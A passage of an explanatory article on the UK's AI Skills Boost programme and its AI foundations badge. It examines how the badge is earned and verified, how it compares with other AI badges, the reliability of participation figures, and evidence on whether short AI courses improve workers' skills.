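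That order has some merit, because someone who has never used a chatbot will find it hard to think critically about one, and a 20-minute course can't cover all of prompts, employment rights and the power of American companies. Some of the critics' complaints also don't apply to every course. Sage's short course doesn't promote Sage's own products, and Accenture's is closer to general AI literacy than to office training, though it is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs.

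The critics are correct about rights. A warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to set shifts or measure performance would find nothing in the published outlines about asking how the system works or challenging its decisions. The critics also have a good point about refusing to use AI. The government's explainer on AI Skills Boost gives "widespread uptake of AI across the economy" as one of the programme's aims. The companies that make the courses want the same thing, and none of them has much reason to teach people when not to use its products.

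The benchmark does include risk, as the government says, but that doesn't mean confidence should come first, because someone who gains confidence without learning to check may make mistakes faster. Gentle (2026) reported in *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it* that Gray Mytton of NCFE, an education charity that awards qualifications, thought workers should learn to challenge an AI tool's answers at the same time as they learned to use it. NCFE had just launched two AI qualifications, so it was also advertising. Still, the method would suit even the shortest badge course. A learner could write a prompt and then spend five minutes looking for mistakes in the answer.

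## Earning the badge, and reading one on a CV

To earn the AI foundations badge, a learner has to complete one AI Skills Boost course that covers all six skills in the benchmark. Skills England gives no other condition. The government's guidance, press release and explainer leave out most of the practical details, such as whether the badge arrives automatically and whether an employer can check it online. Registered learners may find more on the Hub.

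### From finishing the course to holding the badge

Learners can avoid most problems by starting in the right place and keeping their own proof:

1. Register on the Hub and follow the link from a course with the blue AI Skills Boost mark.
2. Use the same email address on the Hub and on the provider's site.
3. Finish every part of the course, including any quiz.
4. Save the provider's certificate, or a screenshot of the completion page that includes a name and date.
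5. Look for the badge in the Hub profile and in email, including the junk folder.
6. If it doesn't arrive, contact the Hub and send the saved proof.

Starting on the Hub matters because Skills England offers its badges for courses "done through the AI Skills Boost programme". Someone who takes Google's *Introduction to Generative AI* on Coursera, for example, may not get the badge. Using one email address is a precaution based on advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which tells people with a missing badge to check first that their addresses match.

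The table separates what the government has announced from what is still unclear.

| Question | Announced | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What proof does a learner need? | Completion of one badge course | Whether the provider confirms it or the learner has to send a certificate |
| Who issues the badge? | It comes through AI Skills Boost, and Skills England has since put its name to it | Whose name is on the badge itself |
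| Is it automatic? | Learners "will receive" it | Whether they have to claim it, and how long it takes |
| How can people share it? | On social media and in CVs | Whether it is an image, a web link or both |
| Does it expire? | Nothing | Whether it has an end date |
| Can an employer check it online? | Nothing | Whether each badge has a public page |

Providers evidently record completions, because they gave DSIT the totals for its launch announcement. But they could have done that without naming anyone, so the Hub's staff may not know who has finished. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in February that UKRI controls the data the Hub collects from its users and that PwC processes it for UKRI. The Hub is therefore probably a better place than Skills England to ask about a missing badge.

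The biggest gap for employers is the lack of information about online checks. Emory University tells its own badge holders that badges are "simply digital image files". An employer can trust one only if it links to a record on a site such as Credly, which hosts badges for many organisations. If the AI foundations badge has no such link, anyone could copy the picture from a colleague's profile. Few people are likely to bother, since the real badge is free and can take as little as 20 minutes to earn. Still, an employer who needs to be certain should ask for other proof.

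The provider's own certificate may be the best proof a learner can show an employer, because it normally names the course. The government's AI foundations badge is the same for all fourteen launch courses, whether they last 20 minutes or nine hours. A learner may get both. IBM, for instance, issues its own badge through Credly.

On a CV, it makes sense to give the course and the date as well as the badge, and to add something the holder has done since:

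> AI foundations badge (AI Skills Boost), November 2026. Course: *AI Basics in 30 Days*, Sage. I use AI to draft replies to customers, and I check each one against the order before sending it.

A recruiter will probably learn more from the last sentence than from the badge.

### Other badges called "AI Foundations"

An "AI Foundations badge" on a CV may not be the government's badge. Two of the programme's founding partners offer badges with almost the same name, and both have tougher conditions.

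To earn IBM's *AI Foundations*, learners complete a course made with ISTE, an American education organisation, design a prototype of an AI product that helps people improve their skills, and score at least 80% on a final assessment. An instructor may grade the project, but learners can also complete it independently. The SAS "AI Foundations Knowledge Badge" requires learners to pass an open-book multiple-choice test.

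The training company e-Careers also offers a credential called *AI Foundations*, for a six-hour online course. The course covers prompts, everyday AI tools and responsible use, so even a description of its contents might not be enough to tell the credential from the government's badge.

The badge is hard to identify by name. The launch press release called it the "AI foundations badge", The Independent called it an "AI skills boost badge", and by June it was a "Skills England digital badge". The blue mark in the Hub's catalogue is a separate label for courses that cover the six skills, and it doesn't show that a person has finished one. A recruiter should start by asking who issued the badge.

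### What completing a course proves

People only have to complete a course to earn the badge, but officials describe it as showing more than that. Smith wrote that it confirms people "have learned all the AI foundation skills". In the benchmark, Skills England presents it to employers as a sign that the holder uses basic AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly.

Covering a skill, completing a course and being able to use the skill are different things. Take checking an AI tool's answers:

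- The course covers the skill if it includes a lesson on it, perhaps a video that advises people to check facts.
- The learner completes the course by reaching the end, possibly while answering emails.
- The learner shows the skill by finding the wrong date in a draft that looks fine.

An employer mostly cares whether the person can find a mistake such as a wrong date. The badge doesn't show that they can, because the benchmark has no pass mark and doesn't require a test. Some providers choose to include a quiz, as Sage does in its short course.

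Even "completing" a course can require very little. During the pandemic, the Department for Education ran the skills toolkit, a website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. Patel recalls that its published figures counted some people as completing a course after they had viewed a resource for three minutes. Nothing suggests that the badge courses do the same, but Skills England doesn't define completion in its guidance, so providers may set different rules.

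The badge is more like a certificate for a short online course on lifting boxes safely than a first aid qualification. Learning News compares it to both a health and safety certificate and a first aid qualification, but the first aid comparison is too generous because the trainer on a workplace first aid course normally watches each person attempt resuscitation on a dummy, and the certificate expires after three years.

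The badge still shows that the holder took the trouble to register for and finish a course that a government agency checked for content. That may be enough for a job in which people occasionally use a chatbot and someone else reads the results, but it is too little for one that involves patients' records or unsupervised emails to customers. Employers can infer little from a missing badge, because plenty of people who use AI well have never taken a course in it.

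### Badges that require a test

Some other organisations set stricter conditions for a free badge. As of April 2024, AWS required people to register for its training site, enrol in a learning plan and score at least 80% on the assessment. They then claimed the badge through Credly, which gave them a link that anyone could use to verify it. An employer could therefore check that the badge was real and what the holder had done to earn it.

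The closest match to the badge courses is probably the Open University's *Skills and strategies for using Generative AI*, a free three-hour course for beginners. It teaches when to use generative AI, how to write prompts and how to check the results. Learners must complete every section and pass a short quiz to get the course's badge. They can also get a separate "statement of participation".

UKRI's Responsible AI programme helped to pay for the course, and UKRI also funds the Hub. Public money was already supporting a beginners' AI badge with a test when the government launched its own without requiring one. Requiring a quiz seems reasonable, even though it would have added some work for the companies.

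A badge can be verifiable online even if the holder didn't have to pass anything to earn it. HotPMO states clearly on the public web page for its *Introductory AI Training* badge (2026) that the holder attended a 90-minute course, so a recruiter who opens the page can see what the badge proves.

| Badge | What the holder must do | Test required? | Online check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI foundations badge | Complete a course covering six skills | No | Unclear |
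| AWS learning badge | Score at least 80% on an assessment | Yes | Yes, through Credly |
| Open University generative AI badge | Complete all sections and pass a quiz | Yes | Unclear |
| IBM "AI Foundations" | Complete a course and a design project, and score at least 80% | Yes | Yes, through Credly |
| SAS "AI Foundations Knowledge Badge" | Pass an open-book assessment | Yes | Unclear |
| HotPMO introductory badge | Attend for 90 minutes | No | Yes |

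The Open University's *Preparing for tomorrow* also requires learners to pass a quiz to earn its badge, but the course is about following developments in AI and judging sources of information. The badge would be a poor guide to whether someone can write a prompt, so recruiters need to check what the test covered as well as whether there was one.

### A quiz can be too easy

Passing some quizzes proves very little. In March 2026, the US Department of Labor and a private company, Arist, launched a free AI course that people took by text message, for about ten minutes a day over seven days. Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues reviewed it in *Make America AI Ready*, on the blog of Princeton University's technology policy centre. They liked the course's emphasis on checking AI output but found that its quiz questions consistently had one "obviously correct" answer.

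One question was why AI sometimes makes false statements with total confidence. Learners could answer that AI is guessing and doesn't know when it is wrong, that it "likes making things up to test you", or that its internet connection was slow. Most adults could rule out the last two without taking the course.

The lesson text included in the review shows an even easier way to pass. In the first four lessons, the correct answer to each of the eleven multiple-choice questions is the longest option, though in one case by only one character. Someone who always picked the longest option would have got all eleven right without knowing anything about AI.

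Castleman and colleagues also gave both right and wrong answers to the same questions. The course showed similar or identical information either way, so a person who had misunderstood something got no extra help.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that someone used AI safely. On day 4, the course suggested giving a chatbot a list of monthly expenses, but on the last day it warned people not to share income data. A learner who followed the earlier lesson could have handed over private financial details and still answered every question correctly.

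Easy quizzes can still help people learn. The reviewers point to good evidence that asking a question just before teaching the answer improves memory. They wanted more open-ended questions, such as how to find out whether a lender will use AI to assess a loan application. The course has one question of this kind, which asks learners to improve the prompt "Write a workout plan" and can't be answered by eliminating silly options.

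The badge courses' quizzes may be much better than this, but if a candidate mentions passing one, it is worth asking what they had to do.

### A short check for recruiters and managers

A recruiter can find out most of what the badge leaves out by asking three questions:

1. Which course did you take, and who provided it?
2. How long did it take you?
3. Did you have to pass a test, and what was in it?

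The recruiter then sets one small task. For an office job, they could give the candidate some rough meeting notes and a chatbot's summary of them, and explain that the summary will go to all staff. The candidate has ten minutes to correct it. The invented example below contains three faults.

| Meeting notes | Chatbot's summary | What the candidate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tom might book the hall if there's money | Tom will book the hall | Put the condition back |
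| Leila to update the price list | Leila will update the price list by Friday | Remove the deadline or ask Leila |
| Marcus away Tuesday, hospital appointment | Marcus is away on Tuesday for a hospital appointment | Keep the absence and remove the reason |

The hospital appointment is the most revealing item because the summary is accurate, so a candidate who only compares the two texts will leave it in. To see that it should come out, the candidate has to think about who will read the summary.

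The candidate then has five minutes to write an instruction that would have prevented at least one of the faults. The instruction has to give the chatbot something specific to do, so "Don't add deadlines that aren't in the notes" would be a good answer, but "Make it more accurate" would not.

The exercise tests prompting, checking and some judgement about risk, which is about half of the benchmark. It doesn't test automation, and a nervous candidate might miss something they would notice at work. Even so, recruiters should learn more from this fifteen-minute exercise than from the badge. They should give it to everyone they interview, including people without the badge, some of whom may do better than those who have it.

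Managers can ask existing staff to show something they recently produced with AI and explain how they checked it, so there is no need to invent a task.

### How employers treat digital badges

It is unclear how much weight employers give the AI foundations badge when they hire. The OECD's description of it as "portable evidence of skills for employees and assurance for employers" is a statement of its purpose, not a finding about recruiters. The IMF research that DSIT cited at the launch linked higher pay to AI skills, not to badges.

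A pilot in the South West of England had more encouraging results. It added digital and AI skills to the employment support for people on the Restart Scheme, a government programme for unemployed people. FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI* reports that this almost doubled participants' chances of finding work, and that they found it sooner. Their training included digital badges endorsed by City & Guilds, a long-established awarding body.

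But they also had workshops with a tutor, one-to-one coaching and supported practice. Any of these could have made more difference than the badges, and someone who takes a short course alone at home gets none of them. The organisations that ran the pilot also reported its results, so the figure deserves some caution. The pilot is decent evidence for well-supported training but very weak evidence for a badge by itself.

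Some applicants also have to get past software before a recruiter sees their badge. According to Hansard, a peer citing an interim report on young people and work told the Lords in July that algorithms now filter a growing share of entry-level job applications before any person reads them. LinkedIn introduced its own badges for skill with AI tools in January 2026, but TechRadar's *LinkedIn will now let you show off how good you are* noted that it was unclear whether the site's filtering tools would take them into account. Applicants should therefore write out the name of the badge and the skills it covers, because software may not read an image of it.

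Many employers may be looking for other qualities. In the same debate, Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs the Mayor of London's task force on AI and jobs, said the task force's data and conversations with employers consistently pointed to a lack of critical thinking, judgement, creative ability and curiosity. A short course can encourage people to question an AI tool's answers, but a badge for completing one is weak evidence of good judgement.

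### What to do after the badge

The sensible next step for most people is another short course, preferably one with a proper test. Government Digital and Data's *artificial intelligence fundamentals* lists beginners' courses that anyone can take, including Google AI Essentials and training linked to Microsoft and AWS certificates. A free course may prepare learners for an exam they have to pay for, so they should check the exam's price before they start.

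The benchmark doesn't mention agents, but people who want to learn about them can look at Government Digital and Data's *artificial intelligence technical curriculum*. Its beginner section includes courses on managing Microsoft's Copilot agents and on machine learning. "Beginner" here seems to mean new to technical work, so someone who has only taken a 20-minute course may find these difficult.

Skills England's more substantial offer is the Level 4 AI and automation practitioner apprenticeship, which helps people apply AI at work. Level 4 is roughly the standard of the first year of a degree, far above the badge. Managers can instead take new apprenticeship units on AI leadership and strategy, which cover some of the same material without a full apprenticeship.

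Small firms may be able to get help with the cost. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced in December that Lloyds would offer them fully funded AI and data apprenticeships, along with bootcamps and masterclasses. Google is providing 5,000 free licences for its Career Certificates, which are online training programmes.

A person can start a badge course alone, but an apprentice needs a job and an employer who agrees to the training. Skills England's apprenticeships are only for England, so a badge holder in Scotland or Wales would have to see what the system there offers. For someone in England who already has a job, the best way to raise the idea with a manager is probably to bring an example of a slow, repetitive task that the training could help to automate.

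## How many people took part, and whether short courses work

AI Skills Boost passed 1.7 million completed courses in the first half of 2026, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The government has not said how many people took those courses, and it doesn't appear to have published the number of AI foundations badges awarded.

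### Courses, accounts and badges

The total builds on the million announced at the launch (exactly 1,001,147), which DSIT added up from the eleven founding companies' own records, including training for their staff. According to the government's explainer, it also includes courses from One Big Thing, the civil service's yearly training drive. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development* lists "AI in Action" as the theme of the 2026 drive, which is also about AI. If DSIT's successors count it the same way, civil servants will add to the total again.

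Nobody in the first million earned the badge at the time, because the UK government introduced the badge and the checked courses together on 28 January. Some people may have taken one of the fourteen courses before then.

The programme's total also counts completed courses, not people. A bank employee who takes three short AI courses on her employer's training site would add three to that total without being counted as registered on the Hub. Hub registrations can include people who complete no courses, such as a retired teacher who registers, looks through the catalogue and leaves.

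| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,001,147 | Courses completed with the eleven companies since June 2025 |
| 28 January | More than 2,000 | People who had registered on the Hub and started learning |
| 19 March | 55,952 | Registered learners on the Hub |
| 24 April | 65,965 | Registered learners on the Hub |
| April | 1.7 million | Courses completed through the whole programme |

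The Hub started slowly. PwC reported just over 2,000 users after seven months and more than 65 events around the country. It had also consulted over 2,000 employers and learners through interviews, surveys and focus groups.

About 1,100 people a day registered between the January launch and 19 March, based on a figure for that date in Baroness Lloyd's Lords answer, published on Parallel Parliament. Over the next five weeks, the rate fell to under 300 a day, based on DSIT's Commons answer of 5 June. Some drop is normal once publicity fades.

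Most of the programme's training almost certainly took place outside the Hub, on the companies' own platforms and in their staff training. The number of completed courses rose by about 700,000 between January and April, the month to which Enterprise Nation dates the 1.7 million. In roughly the same period, the Hub gained about 64,000 learners. If each of them had finished one course, they would account for 9% of the increase. They would have had to finish eleven each to account for all of it. Thirteen more organisations joined the programme in January, and their courses may explain part of the rise, but the government didn't say whether the new total includes them.

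In the June answer, DSIT wrote that the Hub "also hosts" AI Skills Boost, "which delivered over 1 million courses between June 2025 and January 2026". Someone reading that quickly would think a million courses had been delivered through the Hub's website, which had about 2,000 users at the time.

MPs and peers have asked for better figures several times. The Lords question in March was how many people had registered and completed a course, and what proportion came from digitally excluded groups. Lloyd gave only the number registered, so it is unclear whether the Hub is reaching the people who most need help. In April an MP asked for separate figures for individuals and courses, and Kanishka Narayan replied that there was no time to answer before prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session (Parallel Parliament has the exchange). In May DSIT was asked a similar question, and also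 how it tracked the numbers. It gave the number of registrations and the old figure of one million, and promised an update "shortly", but didn't explain how it tracked them.

This matters because the target is to train 10 million workers, but the government has reported progress in courses. Partners added roughly 230,000 courses a month between January and April. At that rate they would reach about 12 million by the end of 2029, and the programme could reach 10 million courses having trained far fewer than 10 million people. Each company could report how many different learners it has had instead of how many courses they took. People who trained with both Google and IBM would still be counted twice, but the bank employee with three courses would be counted once.

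### The skills toolkit's numbers

The government has had trouble with this kind of count before. The skills toolkit, a pandemic website on which the Department for Education spent more than £1 million in 2020, counted some three-minute views as completed courses. Its published take-up figures also included web hits as "registrations", according to Patel.

Both choices made the toolkit look more successful than it was. One person who clicked on a course, closed it and came back twice could count as three registrations. Someone who spent four minutes on a course and found it too hard could count as having completed it.

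After FE Week revealed this, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official figures, raised concerns and the department paused publication. The toolkit closed after two years. FE Week said the unreliable data had misled Parliament about the toolkit's success. The newspaper was defending its own story, but departments don't usually stop publishing figures over trivial complaints.

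The AI Skills Boost numbers are probably better than that. Registering on the Hub requires an account, and the companies report completions rather than clicks. But there is no common definition of completion, so one large company could raise the total a lot by counting everyone who opened the last page of a course. Outsiders couldn't detect this because DSIT withheld the figures for each company. Sue Pember of HOLEX concluded that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers".

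### Confidence, use and better work

Even an accurate count of participants wouldn't show whether the courses work. A short course might make people more confident with AI, get them to use it more often or improve the work they do with it. Confidence is the easiest to measure, since a provider can ask about it at the end of the course. Use takes longer to measure, because many people try a new tool for a week and then return to their old habits, and measuring quality requires someone to examine the work itself.

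A course can easily increase people's confidence and use of AI without improving their work. An employee might finish a course feeling confident, use a chatbot every day and send customers more mistakes than before. The course would still count as a success in a learner satisfaction survey.

DSIT's estimate of the programme's value depends on the third kind of change. It assumes that training raises each worker's output by an average of 1%, equivalent to about 22 minutes of a 37-hour week. Someone who took the shortest course would have to save as much time every week as the course took, and use that time productively. Because the 1% is an average over all 10 million workers, if only a quarter of them changed how they worked, each would have to gain about an hour and a half a week. That's plausible for someone who writes all day, but much less so for a bus driver.

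An employer could test this fairly cheaply. Take a housing association with 200 office staff:

1. Draw names at random, so that half take a badge course in January and half in April.
2. In March, give everyone the same task, such as answering a tenant's complaint with a chatbot's help.
3. Have someone mark the answers without knowing who has taken the course.
4. Compare the two groups' marks, how confident they feel and how often they have used AI at work.

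The random draw is important because people who volunteer for a course are often keener on the technology to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would make the course look more effective than it is. If the trained group felt more confident but made just as many mistakes, the employer would know to add practice in checking. The same method could compare a 20-minute course with a nine-hour one.

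The government may eventually produce evidence of its own. In the explainer, it promises to monitor the programme and measure its economic returns more accurately. Enterprise Nation says partners have joined working groups on badging and evaluation. In an April answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan told MPs that evaluations of most government-funded AI courses were still under way because the field was so new, though his examples did not include the badge courses.

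Other governments also find short courses hard to judge. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) reported that, of 8,000 people who finished a career transition programme in information and communications technology between June 2022 and March 2025, 44% found a new role or employment within six months. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar people would have found work anyway. The ministry generally doesn't track job placements after shorter courses, because those courses are meant to help people do better in the jobs they already have. This is a sensible reason and applies to the badge courses too, but it means evaluators have to measure the quality of people's everyday work, which is harder than counting job placements.

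### What the June 2026 study can show

Ameen's study *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* is the closest thing to official advice on effective AI training. Ameen mostly collected the views and experience of people who work on skills, although the title suggests a comparison of training methods.

The study has three parts. Ameen held 23 online workshops of about two and a half hours each, six to set the scope and 17 on particular industries. Close to 150 organisations took part. Participants included policymakers, academics and training providers, although people sometimes describe them all as employers. Ameen then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

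The second part is ten case studies, each based on an interview of about an hour. Workshop participants had named nine of the ten organisations as successful or promising examples. The third part is the survey of 536 people, whom Ameen recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for a fee. Screening questions limited the survey to people in the UK who held senior or decision-making roles, and further checks removed careless and duplicate answers.

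These methods are good for identifying barriers to training. When asked what barriers they faced to taking part, 42% of respondents named cost and 32% named fear of failing in technical areas. The most common complaint about existing courses, from 51%, was a lack of flexibility and accessibility. Free online courses address at least cost and the lack of flexibility and accessibility.

They are much less useful for finding out what works. The study has no comparison group, and the case studies come from organisations that others already considered promising. A firm that followed the same advice and saw no benefit would probably not appear. Each organisation also reviewed the draft about itself, which helps with accuracy but is unlikely to reveal failures.

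The survey covers an unusual group of employers. About 97% of respondents said their organisation used AI, while a few months earlier the ONS had put the figure for all businesses at about 25%. London firms are also overrepresented. Ameen calls this "also a strength" because it gives insight into firms actively dealing with AI. That's fair for some purposes, but the badge courses are for beginners, many of whom work in places where nobody uses AI yet.

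The report also has smaller problems. Ameen built some of its anonymous quotations by combining what several people had said, so a quotation may not be one person's testimony. Training providers helped to describe good training, and may prefer the kind they sell. Skills England reviewed the workshop questions and the case studies. The UK government's *Skills for AI*, the page that introduces the study, describes it as "co-developed" by the agency, though the opinions are Ameen's. The advice is still informed professional opinion, and most of it is sensible.

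### The badge courses against the six principles

Ameen turned the findings into six principles with the acronym PRIMES: training should be practical, reachable, integrated, modular, expandable and sustainable. The study breaks them down into 29 criteria that could support a scheme for approving providers. Skills England hasn't said that it has assessed any badge courses against these criteria.

Short online courses do best on two of the study's criteria, "modular" and "expandable". Modular training comes in small units that people can take at their own pace. Ameen suggests units of 30 to 90 minutes that build on each other for small firms and frontline staff, so the study isn't evidence against short courses. Sage's 30-day course of short daily lessons closely follows this idea. A single 20-minute course is only one unit, and learners have to find the next one themselves.

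Training is expandable if it can grow quickly and teaches skills that people can use with different tools. An online course can take another thousand learners at almost no extra cost, and the benchmark gives all the badge courses a common core. Courses that spend much of their time on the maker's own product are less effective at teaching skills that carry over to other tools.

The courses partly meet the **reachable** principle. They are free and open at any hour, which is an advantage over a classroom. But the criteria also include paid or protected time to learn, and personal support for those who need it. Even a free course takes time that a care worker may not have. Ameen also found that some people on low incomes have only a phone for learning, which many courses don't support. The Hub's confusing pages are another obstacle for the people this principle is meant to help.

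Some courses are more practical than others. The criteria call for practice on realistic tasks from the learner's own job and clear teaching on when not to use AI. Sage's short course has exercises on presentations and to-do lists, which would suit an office worker but not a bricklayer. Google's published objectives cover what generative AI is and how it works, but don't mention any job tasks.

**Integrated** training fits an employer's own systems and rules. The badge courses are weakest here, because a public course can't cover which chatbot a nurse's hospital allows or what she may type into it. Ameen found that defence often can't use generic training at all, because staff need to learn inside secure systems. The study treats copyright and ownership as core content for the creative industries, but the badge courses' published outlines don't mention copyright. The benchmark does help with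 one criterion for integrated training, that employers should be able to recognise what a learner has covered.

The last principle, **sustainable**, means keeping the training up to date and following up with learners. Ameen suggests that providers return to it after three and six months, and monitor whether it improves learners' confidence, quality of use and decisions. This is close to the test the housing association could run. Learners get the badge at the end of the course, and Skills England doesn't ask anyone to come back later.

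It is unreasonable to expect a 20-minute course to meet all 29 criteria, and failing some of them doesn't prove that a course is useless, since the study didn't test whether the courses work. Many of the criteria are for employers to meet. A manager could help a good deal by giving staff an hour at work for the course, telling them which tools they may use, having each person try one real task and asking three months later how it is going.

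Skills England's own advice supports this. Slater, the agency's deputy director for insight and analysis, wrote that effective training is "not just about sending staff on a course", and Ameen warns in the executive summary against treating AI skills as "a one-off course". The badge requires only one course, which is compatible with this advice if the badge is a first step. But an employer who just sends staff a link and counts the badges is doing what the agency's researchers advise against.

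### Longer, supported training in Barnsley

The government is also paying for more tailored training in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, which it named the UK's first "Tech Town" in February 2026, a place to try out AI in public services and local businesses. The town's AI Upskilling Challenge Fund is for "bespoke and in-depth" training that reaches people who might otherwise miss out or who need more personal support, according to the UK government's *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff*.

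*Barnsley AI Upskilling Fund*, the UK government's grant notice, gives cost, difficulty reaching people and a lack of tailored courses as the reasons for the fund. It also cites an ONS finding that firms adopting advanced digital technologies are around 19% more productive per worker. This is weak evidence for training, because well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to buy new technology.

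On 3 November four projects won a share of just over £800,000. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026) describes them:

- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff and the wider community for practical taster sessions.
- Atheni will train 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, using AI set up around each firm's own documents.
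- Fossu, which trades as Ignite AI, will work with 100 residents, including women returning to work and young people, on problems that local businesses and communities face.
- Optimise Cyber Solutions will help twenty small businesses to go beyond basic awareness and use AI safely in their work.

Atheni's project differs most clearly from a badge course because its learners will work on quotes, tenders and safety paperwork from their own firms. This is what Ameen means by "practical" and "integrated". The college's taster sessions may be more like a short course, but with a trainer in the room.

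Ignite AI already runs a longer course in the town, which gives some idea of what this support involves. The ten-week programme for small business owners began on 15 September and is free to learners, with money from DSIT. Ignite AI lists a weekly two-hour online session, in-person clinics and access to mentors. Learners cover prompts and choosing tools safely in the first three weeks, then use AI for marketing and admin. In weeks eight and nine they build a working process for their own business and revise it after feedback, and in week ten they present what they have learned. The weekly sessions alone total about 20 hours, sixty times the length of the shortest badge course.

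There is little evidence so far that this course works better, although it gives people far more practice and somebody is there to help when they get stuck. Ignite AI advertises "2–5 hours saved per week" and more than 140 people trained, but doesn't say on the same page who measured the saving or how. Even the lower figure is over 5% of a 37-hour week, five times what DSIT assumed for AI Skills Boost. People who give up ten evenings for a course are also likely to be unusually motivated. The evenings are a barrier too, since a parent without childcare might manage a 20-minute course but drop out of this one before week two.

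Supported training also differs in cost and scale. The government hoped the fund would support hundreds of businesses from the summer, but it announced the winners in November, and the two projects with a stated number of firms cover 26 between them. If all four projects reached 1,000 people, the cost would be just over £800 per person. Training 10 million workers at that price would take more than £8 billion. Supported training would have to do much more good per person to justify replacing free courses, but it could be offered alongside them to people who wouldn't finish an online course or whose mistakes with AI would be serious.

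The Cabinet Office wrote in November that the Barnsley projects "could set a national blueprint", before they had any results to report. Ignite AI's course has limited places, so if too many people apply, the organisers could draw names and offer the others a badge course in the meantime. Three months later, they could give both groups the same piece of work.
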